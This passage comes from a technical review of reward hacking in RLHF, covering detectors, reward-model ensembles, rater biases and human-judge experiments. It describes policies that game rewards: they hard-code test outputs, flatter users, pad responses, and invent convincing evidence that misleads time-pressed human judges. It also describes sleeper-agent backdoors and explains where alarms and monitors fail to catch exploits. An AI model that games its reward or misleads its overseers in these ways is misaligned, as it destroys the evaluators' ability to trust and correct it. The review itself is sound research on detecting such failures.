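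| Policy | Against no penalty, helpful prompts | Against no penalty, harmless prompts | Against a KL penalty, helpful prompts | Against a KL penalty, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 61 | 72 | 53 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53 | 63 | 73 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 56 | 61 | 67 | 53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52 | 58 | 67 | 52 |

The distance penalty helped most on the harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone had left some exploits. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest on the helpfulness prompts. Miao and colleagues' explanation is that a KL penalty limits changes in the probability of every word, whereas the distance penalty lets the policy write differently as long as the representation stays near the reference.

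### The reference is the earlier policy

A reward model is reliable where its labelled data are plentiful, but this alarm measures distance from what the starting model wrote, which can differ from the labelled data. For example, if the starting model often wrote long itineraries and the labelled set contained none, the alarm would pass itineraries that the reward model had never been trained to score. The alarm would also flag a policy for learning to write tables of train times if the starting model never wrote them, even if the labelled set contained many accurately labelled ones.

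Miao and colleagues address this in a proof. They assume that the labelled responses come from the starting model's distribution, which they consider reasonable because developers usually build preference data that way. They also assume that the score is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. Because limited data leave the true weights uncertain, they calculate the lowest reward a response could have under any plausible weights. This equals the estimated reward minus a multiple of a distance like the one above. In the proof they measure this distance from zero, and they then move the centre to the reference mean. The distance penalty therefore makes the estimate deliberately pessimistic for responses whose reward is poorly known.

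The paper's own experiments do not fit the first assumption very well. Anthropic's comparisons date from 2022, before any of the four policies existed, and the policies' starting versions were trained on ShareGPT. The alarm seems to have worked anyway, perhaps because both sources consist of ordinary assistant conversations. The proof also treats the weights that generated the labels as the true ones. If the raters have a consistent bias, those weights include it, and pessimism about estimation errors does not correct it.

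### What GPT-4 can count as an exploit

The evidence that outliers are exploits depends on GPT-4's list, which covers only three conspicuous faults: repetition, caution and straying off the subject. GPT-4 would have had no reason to mark flattery or a confident falsehood about the Eiffel Tower. Either response could sit in the middle of the reference distribution and count as normal, and the plots would look just as clean.

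The faults on the list are also presumably rare in a model fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. If so, that would explain part of the agreement between the alarm and GPT-4, since a detector of rare behaviour will tend to flag the same behaviour as criteria that pick out rare faults.

Miao and colleagues defend GPT-4 as a judge by citing earlier studies in which its verdicts were close to people's. For the win rates, they used a prompt with the highest reported agreement with people and showed GPT-4 each pair of responses twice, reversing the order the second time. These are sensible precautions against random error and a preference for whichever response comes first, but they do not help with mistakes that GPT-4 and people may share, such as overlooking errors in assertive answers. The 2024 paper adds that GPT-4's win rates depend on how the prompt is worded.

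### A shared bias counts as relevant

Miao and colleagues describe the bottleneck as a filter that removes information irrelevant to human preference, and their main example is length. Annotators often favour detailed answers, and a reward model can learn to reward length instead. Miao and colleagues consider length itself irrelevant, although detail can be relevant. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote considerably shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model.

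But the training objective favors whatever helps predict the recorded labels, whether or not they are biased. If raters pick the longer of two answers regardless of detail, length helps predict the labels, and the objective favors keeping it despite the bottleneck's penalty. We would expect the shorter responses if detail predicted Anthropic's labels better than length did, so they do not show that the bottleneck removes a bias the raters actually have.

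A strong bottleneck might discard a weak bias. If the travel assistant's raters choose the direct recommendation in 55.5% of otherwise equal comparisons, knowing which response is direct improves the prediction by only about 0.006 per pair. But the bottleneck would be just as likely to discard a genuine preference of the same size.

The alarm may also miss exploits of a strong bias in the raters' choices, such as a preference for responses that sound decisive. A perfect bottleneck would keep only what predicts those choices, which is essentially the score itself. A response that scores well because it is useful would then have the same representation as one that scores equally well because it sounds decisive, and no distance measure could separate them. InfoRM does not compress that far, and the paper does not test this case, but the reasoning suggests that better compression could make the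 alarm less sensitive to this kind of exploit.

Suppose the encoder did give directness a coordinate of its own. The alarm would still be unlikely to flag it, for a reason that follows from the formula for d². If a fraction p of the reference responses share a feature, they widen the reference distribution in that feature's direction. As a result, the squared distance from μ to the average position of those responses can never exceed

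(1 − p)/p.

For the travel assistant, p is 0.1 and the limit is 9, just under the threshold of 9.21 in the two-coordinate example. With 128 coordinates, 9 is hardly noticeable, since an ordinary response has a squared distance of about 128 and the alarm starts at about 168. The policy could go from 10% direct recommendations to 50% or 100% without much change in MOP, provided that each recommendation resembled those the starting model wrote. This shift would not trigger early stopping, and the distance penalty would do little to prevent it.

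A population-level alarm on the same representations would do better because it could compare averages. If directness had its own coordinate, the rise from 10% to 50% would move the average by 1.3 standard deviations, while the standard error with 100 responses is about 0.1 standard deviations. The two-worlds proof implies that this alarm still could not show whether the raters were wrong.

For a feature shared by one reference response in 1,000, the limit is 999, so the alarm could flag it easily. The mislabelled Sudoku grids ending in 7 were such a case. Whether MOP can respond to an exploit depends on how rare the exploit's features were in the earlier policy's responses and whether the encoder represents them. Wrong labels and covariate shift can each produce both exploits that MOP can respond to and exploits that it can't.

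### A detector trained on exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, rather than waiting for a policy to drift. They also train a classifier, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal representation. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when it evades the Auditor, so each has to improve as the other does.

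The Auditor needs examples of genuine and exploitative responses. The genuine ones are responses that raters preferred, which the researchers also checked against "task-specific ground-truth metrics". The exploitative ones come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring responses may simply be good, so a filter selects the suspicious ones. For each prompt, the step from the rejected response's representation to the preferred one's gives a local preference direction. C is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the step from the rejected response to the Hacker's. G is the reward the Hacker's response earns beyond the preferred response, as a multiple of the gap between preferred and rejected. The filter's score is

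S = (1 − C) × G.

If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses receive rewards of 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. If the Hacker's response lies in a different direction from the preference direction, with C at 0.2, S is 1.6 and the response is a good candidate for an exploit. If it lies exactly in the preference direction, C is 1 and S is zero, however high its reward.

In the second stage, a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine. When γ = 2, a response with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. "Gaming" means code that passes visible tests by trickery, such as hard-coding the expected outputs.

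| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary training | InfoRM | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.7% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 65.2 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 206 | 157 |
| Gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| Pass rate on held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.0% | 38.4% |

The results for two other language models were similar. Some of these measures are more reliable than GPT-4's list of faults, because the sycophancy test uses questions with known answers and the coding test runs the code. The comparison with InfoRM covers only the 2024 reward model, without the distance penalty or early stopping, so it does not show which alarm is better.

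The Auditor's own accuracy is less clear. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 over the three tasks, but Beigi and colleagues also report that it misclassified only 4 to 7% of genuine responses and 5 to 9% of exploits. Those error rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same examples, so the figures presumably come from different test sets. The Auditor also learns to detect particular kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias detected the other fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

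The exploit examples in the Auditor's training data add no information about the target preference, because the filter computes S from the reward model and the existing labels. The filter could even mark a better answer of an unfamiliar kind as an exploit. The check on the genuine examples does add information, because a known answer or a working program is evidence that did not come from the raters. To that extent the Auditor is more than a novelty alarm, and the two-worlds proof does not rule out that it can detect wrong labels. The ablations do not show how much the check contributed, because they vary how the researchers chose the exploits, not whether they checked the genuine responses.

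The Auditor brought sycophancy almost back to its starting level. This would be unexpected if raters had consistently preferred agreement, because agreeable falsehoods should then have lain close to the preference direction, where the filter tends to miss them. Perhaps most of the sycophancy came from the reward model overgeneralizing a reasonable preference, or perhaps the checked examples taught the Auditor to distinguish agreement from accuracy.

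Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures may need other measures if they align with the preference direction or result from deficiencies in the preference data. The travel assistant's bias would meet both conditions. There is no ground-truth metric for whether a recommendation or a list of options serves a traveller better, so the "genuine" examples would be the ones the raters chose. An Auditor trained on them would learn to treat a direct recommendation as a sign of quality.

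## Disagreement among reward models, and errors they share

A disagreement alarm needs several reward models, trained separately on the same task, but no access to their internal representations.

The idea works because more than one reward model usually fits the same labelled set. Gleave and Irving (2022) explain in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that many parameter settings give similar predictions on the training data but may give different predictions on new inputs. In the Eiffel Tower example with accurate raters, one reward model may learn to score accuracy and another to score tone, and their scores will differ on a false answer that sounds confident.

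If raters preferred confident falsehoods, both reward models would learn that preference and their scores would agree. So in principle, the alarm goes off when coverage is thin but not when labels are systematically wrong. It should also not go off when raters are divided, because if they split evenly between two answers, well-trained reward models should all predict 50%.

Some disagreement means very little, because two reward models with identical preferences can give responses to the same prompt scores that differ by a constant offset. Eisenstein and colleagues limit these offsets by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Reward models also disagree on ordinary inputs. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten reward models trained under identical conditions, whose scores for the accepted responses in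 RewardBench had a median variance of 3.8 to 5.1, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Part of that spread may be offsets. An alarm therefore has to detect a rise above the usual level of disagreement.

Gleave and Irving also tested how well disagreement tracks error. They trained one model on human comparisons of summaries, then used its predictions to generate labels for an ensemble. This gave them the correct probability for every comparison and ruled out systematic label error. Even so, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. In a separate test with human labels, using disagreement to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected the reward models were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained language model.

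### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues could test that suspicion because they did the pretraining themselves. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a language model learns from ordinary text before developers fine-tune it on labelled data. The team pretrained five copies of the T5 model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them.

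The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models differed much more when they were used to select responses. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points higher on average than an unselected summary. The average gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when scored by models from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent improvement disappeared when the scoring model came from a different pretraining run, even though it differed only in its random seeds. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models from the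 same run and 6% by chance.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how pairs of reward models ranked them.

This is the pattern a disagreement alarm needs. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not set a threshold or run an alarm, so we can only infer how well one would have worked. Some of the growth in disagreement may also simply reflect similarity among the summaries. If the trained policy writes five similar summaries, their scores are close together and small errors are enough to reorder them.

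### What averaging gains

The researchers then combined five reward models into an ensemble. They used either the mean of the five scores or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes responses that the models disagree about. The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, using the largest reward models to choose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

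| Score used for selection | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| The same, minus the standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Average of five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| The same, minus the standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped, as Gleave and Irving's explanation would predict. Penalizing disagreement improved on plain averaging here only with the smallest reward models on summaries, and only slightly. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging, which lets errors cancel.

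The judge in this table was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same labels, so it may share the ensemble's mistakes. The researchers also evaluated the responses with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those labels. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's evaluations showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the responses worse, so the T5 judge probably failed to detect some exploits.

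An earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It used five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Penalizing disagreement among the models, or using the lowest of their five scores, prevented overoptimization in best-of-n selection with n as high as 12,500. Both methods still worked when a quarter of the labels were flipped, but plain averaging did not. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. The original labels came from a gold reward model and the flips had no consistent direction, so there was no rater bias for the ensemble to learn. That may explain some of the difference from Eisenstein and colleagues' results, but the two studies also used different models, data and training procedures.

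### When a quiet alarm means a larger error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what averaging removes and what disagreement measures. Suppose that J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and that their offsets match. Then

variance of the average score's error = σ² × [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J.

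The two quantities add up to σ², so any error in the individual models that does not appear as disagreement remains in the average.

If five reward models each have an error variance of σ² = 1 and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, their average has an error variance of 0.36 and their disagreement is 0.64. If the correlation is 0.9, the average has an error variance of 0.92 and the disagreement is only 0.08. The disagreement signal is one-eighth as large in the second case, although the average is much less reliable. Adding more models with the same correlation would never bring the average's error variance below 0.9.

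*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly an average over separate training runs converges as the ensemble grows. Averaging does not remove an error that every run makes, however large the ensemble is.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, which is the two-worlds argument applied to an ensemble. If all five reward models score an answer one point higher as a list than as a paragraph, the list may really be better or they may all overrate it.

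### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues found five reward exploits that persisted even when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs. They report that all the members scored these patterns as improvements.

One shared error was a bias toward lists. During reinforcement learning on the assistant task, the share of replies in list format rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. In the labelled data, lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the raters had shown no obvious preference for them.

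The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In this case, the preferred summaries in the labeled data were also slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more. But the policy's summaries were far longer than was typical of either group.

The other two exploits came from rewarding factual consistency. The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a brief, vague statement is hard to contradict.

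The contrast between lists and length suggests that reward models can share an error either because they all learn a bias in the labels or because they all extend a reasonable pattern too far. The error with lists looks more like the second and the error with length like a mixture of both, but neither case is clear.

Labels could still be responsible for the lists, because a very small bias would be enough. Suppose the policy also started with 8% lists and training reached its ideal solution. With the KL penalty used in this run (λ = 0.05), the amplification formula implies that a list earned only about 0.12 extra reward. Raters would produce that difference by choosing the list in 53% of otherwise equal comparisons. Lists would then make up about 8.4% of the preferred responses and 7.6% of the rejected ones, both of which round to 8%. However, a label bias should have reached all five members,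 and only three of them pushed lists to about 50%.

The preference for longer summaries may not have been a mistake. Suppose readers like summaries more as they lengthen from 20 words to 40, because they cover more of the post, but find 80 words tedious. If all the labelled summaries have between 20 and 40 words, accurate raters will usually choose the longer one. Five reward models trained on those labels could each learn that longer is better and give their highest scores to 80-word summaries. The models could give exactly the same scores if the raters were instead too fond of length and would have chosen the 80-word summaries themselves.

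Researchers have blamed copying on biased labels before. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences. Its developers believed that labellers under time pressure had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Nobody has shown that this happened in the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

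New labels from the original raters would only partly distinguish the two explanations. If the raters reject the policy's long summaries, the reward models have extrapolated badly, but if they approve, either the summaries could be better or the raters could be biased.

A population-level alarm that counted lists or measured length would very probably have detected both changes. This is an inference, because Eisenstein and colleagues compared these statistics after identifying the exploits by hand. Such an alarm also requires someone to think of counting lists, whereas a disagreement alarm does not require anyone to choose a feature in advance.

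### Agreement far from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest why the ensemble's estimated uncertainty about these exploits was so low. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model's preference switches from one answer to the other, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy that keeps raising its reward moves away from that boundary, into a region where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

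Distance from the training data can hide disagreement among reward models. Suppose five reward models add between 0.5 and 1.5 points for every ten extra words. For a summary that is ten words longer than its rival, their estimates of how often it would win range from 62% to 82%. For one that is 80 words longer, they range from 98% to almost 100%. The spread shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than 2, even though no rater compared summaries that differed this much in length.

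The underlying scores diverge instead, with the gap between the highest and lowest growing from 1 point to 8. An alarm that compared scores instead of probabilities would therefore still work in this example. It would fail if the five models had learned almost the same slope, which is more likely when they share labels and pretraining data.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) describes the general problem that a typical neural network bases its confidence on how far an input lies from the decision boundary, which is not guaranteed to reflect the input's distance from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift away from the labelled data, which is close to what the distance alarm in the previous section does.

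Models can also share a weakness without learning it from the same faulty labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that learned mathematics from other language models' evaluations of its solutions, with no labelled answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but as with a single evaluator, accuracy improved at first and then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

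### Biases in five recent reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were fairly small and shared a design. Fein and colleagues (ICML 2026) examined five public reward models that people use. Four were recent and performed well on benchmarks, and one led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. Three of the recent models came from the same training pipeline, so the five are not fully independent.

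| Bias | Status | What the five reward models did | Effect of a simple correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Known | The older model favoured long answers; the four recent ones penalized them | Mostly removed |
| Overconfidence | Known | All penalized hedging | Mostly removed |
| Agreement with the user | Known | All often favoured the user's wrong answer | Mixed, with serious side effects |
| Position of an option | New | All favoured some positions over others | Reduced in some models |
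| Style of particular language models | New | All showed weak correlations with reward | Judged unsuitable |

The length results come from school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be padded without becoming wrong. A recent model from the Allen Institute for AI chose a concise correct solution over an incorrect one 81% of the time, but only 56% of the time when the correct solution was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this bias against long answers to training data that developers had curated to remove the earlier preference for them.

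To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers kept only the questions that a model could answer correctly without a hint, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

The position bias appeared in questions that listed several options, where the reward models were more accurate when the correct option was in certain positions. To measure style, the researchers calculated how probable a response was under one language model compared with the others in a panel of ten. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy could therefore earn some extra reward by imitating another model's style.

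Fein and colleagues did not test a disagreement alarm, but their results suggest that an ensemble of these five models would probably disagree about padded solutions, because the older model and the recent ones lean in opposite directions. The ensemble would give much less warning about a confident wrong answer, since all five models tend to prefer it to a hedged one. Even reward models from different developers can share a bias, and the study does not establish whether that bias came from the labels.

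### Removing a bias that someone has identified

The correction works inside the reward model. To remove the penalty for hedging, the researchers took the same answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the model's internal representations of each group and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction p that represents hedging. For any new response with representation h, they computed

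h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. The reward model then calculates its score from what remains.

Before the correction, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the reward model. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The corrected models still tended to prefer a direct answer on questions they could answer, and generally preferred a hedged one on questions they got wrong.

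For length, the Allen Institute model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56% to 76%, with no loss on concise ones. The older DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose solutions fell from 84% to 47%. This drop was also a success in a sense, because the model performed at chance on concise solutions and had only appeared to recognise correct mathematics when the correct solution was longer.

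Agreement with the user was harder to remove, because a user's suggestion is sometimes right. On one set of mathematics questions, the correction raised the rate at which the Allen Institute model favoured wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. On the questions the model had got wrong unaided, it benefited from a correct suggestion 28% of the time, down from 96%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful information for a single direction to capture.

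This correction does not depend on whether a bias came from the labels or from extrapolation. But someone has to first suspect the feature and decide that it should not affect the reward.

The side effects looked small on general benchmarks. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the researchers' formal test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When they used the length correction to choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

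*Reward Bias Substitution*, by several of the same researchers, proves that removing a bias, shifting it to another feature and overcorrecting it can all produce identical benchmark scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each one. To tell them apart, a developer has to examine what a policy writes after optimising the corrected reward, and track other features as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published corrections that the paper reviews came with enough evidence to do this. The best-of-64 test provides some of this evidence, because it examined responses that the corrected reward model selected, but it measured only their length and accuracy, not whether they had become more confident.

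## Checking against better labels: rushed human judges and planted judge biases

To tell an improvement from an exploit, a developer needs a better source of labels than the one used for the reward, such as an answer key or a more careful rater. These sources usually cost too much to use throughout training, but researchers can use them afterwards to check what the policy learned from the cheaper labels.

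### Three minutes to judge an argument

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies on two tasks with known answers, then asked people to judge the outputs under time pressure. The judges did not know whether an output was produced before or after training.

One task, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The answer key came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. The other task, APPS, consists of programming problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

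None of the training rewards fully measured correctness. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from verdicts that people gave, without a time limit, on earlier answers and arguments. The general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users write prompts and compare two models' responses. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated the way people check code. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward matched people's verdicts fairly well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's and higher than the 0.49 between people's verdicts and full correctness.

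For the final check, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each QuALITY answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
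| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the human judges ended up less accurate than chance. The last column shows that wrongly approved outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, which are relative increases of 59% and 62%. The paper's abstract gives the percentage-point increases as percentages. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

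Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible judges don't explain the increase either. The programming result is the least certain, with ten judges and a p-value of 0.049. The judges also tried about as hard as before. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, and the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions.

The judges' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the policy often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both options. Afterwards, it invented more convincing evidence and argued for only one side. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the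 full set, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and wrong approvals increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the main cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The programming reward is a clear case of systematic label error. It accepted any program that passed two easy tests, and this rule applied equally to new and old programs. New labels from the ten students would not have exposed the mistake, because the students' approval rose too.

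The researchers did not run a novelty alarm. The trained policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so a population-level alarm that counted these features would probably have fired. The same alarm could equally have fired for a policy that had learned to handle more special cases correctly.

### A probe that recognised only planted deception

Wen and colleagues tested another kind of detector that needs no answer key. Researchers at Anthropic had developed it for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector compares a model's internal representations of two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is helpful and one in which it denies this. The difference between them gives a direction, and the detector measures how far the representation of each new response lies along it.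 On a sleeper agent, it separated bad outputs from good ones with an AUROC of 99.3%.

For their own test, Wen and colleagues replaced the single direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. Even the best setting did little better than chance on the policy trained with RLHF. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, and the switch is detectable in its representation, whereas a policy that has learned to write plausible programs may produce right and wrong ones in the same way. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it shows that success at detecting planted deception is a poor guide to success at detecting errors that a flawed reward encourages.

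### What the reward model could not read

A later critique weakens the claim that these policies came from ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that neither QuALITY reward model received the passage when scoring an answer. The policy received only about the first 500 tokens. In a check using GPT-4o, this was too little to determine the answer for 86% to 89% of the questions. Under these conditions, the policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue well.

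Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. When they kept these changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but not all of the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward. They also found that roughly a third of the APPS problem descriptions were cut off, but did not rerun the APPS training.

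Wen and colleagues replied that training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second point is reasonable, but the original paper described the pipeline as standard and did not mention the missing passages.

When raters can see a passage that the reward model can't, the resulting error is not clearly covariate shift or systematic label error. Suppose the raters are accurate, and arguments with quotations usually support the right answer. The reward model then learns to reward quotations. Once the policy starts inventing them, the raters still apply the same rule, but the same kind of argument, judged without the passage, now deserves a lower score. Training on new labels would lower the reward model's scores for all arguments with quotations, but the model would need the passage to tell real quotations from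 fake ones.

So the QuALITY results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead people. They are still good evidence that approval can rise when correctness doesn't, because the human judges approved more wrong answers, regardless of how the policy learned to write them.

Other work has found similar gaps. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating above 80%, but on a benchmark about marketplace advice it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared people's choices between answers to clinical cases with the answers' scores on more detailed criteria. The preferred answers tended to be longer and to score worse on the criteria most critical to safety.

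### A judge with a known bias

An answer key shows that something is wrong with a reward, but not which of its many biases is responsible. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one bias at a time. Their environment, called CHERRL, has no reward model trained on comparisons. A prompted language model instead grades each response against written criteria, known as a rubric. The reward is

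clean score + 0.5 × b,

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge. A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has the planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the clean score separately as their reference for quality.

This design isolates systematic label error. The biased judge grades every new response by the same rule, so the policy in effect receives fresh labels from a biased rater at every step.

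The policy had 4 billion parameters, and both judges used the same 27-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried four biases on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The lexical bias favoured particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias favoured kind closing phrases, the self-praise bias favoured responses that praised themselves, and the format bias favoured a fixed structure.

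The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare on those tasks for the policy to discover them in time. The table shows when each exploit took hold.

| Dataset | Bias | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
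| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Onset here means the first step at which the average bonus and the feature's share of top-scoring responses both pass a threshold, not the first appearance of the feature. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. By onset, roughly 16% to 24% of all responses were already receiving the bonus.

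The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each dataset, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset, although there were only three runs per dataset. This is probably because the clean score already encourages a feature that accompanies good work, so the exploit starts sooner.

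Once an exploit had begun, its growth depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When prompted directly, the policy produced the lexical, tone and self-praise features at least 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time, and the format exploit spread the most slowly. Changing the size of the bonus changed when the exploit began but hardly affected how quickly it grew from 20% to 30%.

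Benchmark scores confirmed that exploiting a planted bias harmed the policies. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias, while the three policies that exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The three exploiting policies scored between 36.1 and 44.4, so one of them still improved on the starting model.

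The clean judge has no planted bias, so its labels are better than a biased judge's, but any bias the underlying model already had still counts as quality. Two of the researchers graded a sample of responses themselves and differed from the clean judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small next to a bonus of 0.5. But this average doesn't show the direction of the errors, and a small error could matter after training if it always favoured the same feature.

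### An agent that looks for exploits in the training log

Wang and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model with tools for reading samples and running calculations. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total reward at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a possible exploit, counts how often the suspected feature occurs, and then narrows down when that frequency began to rise.

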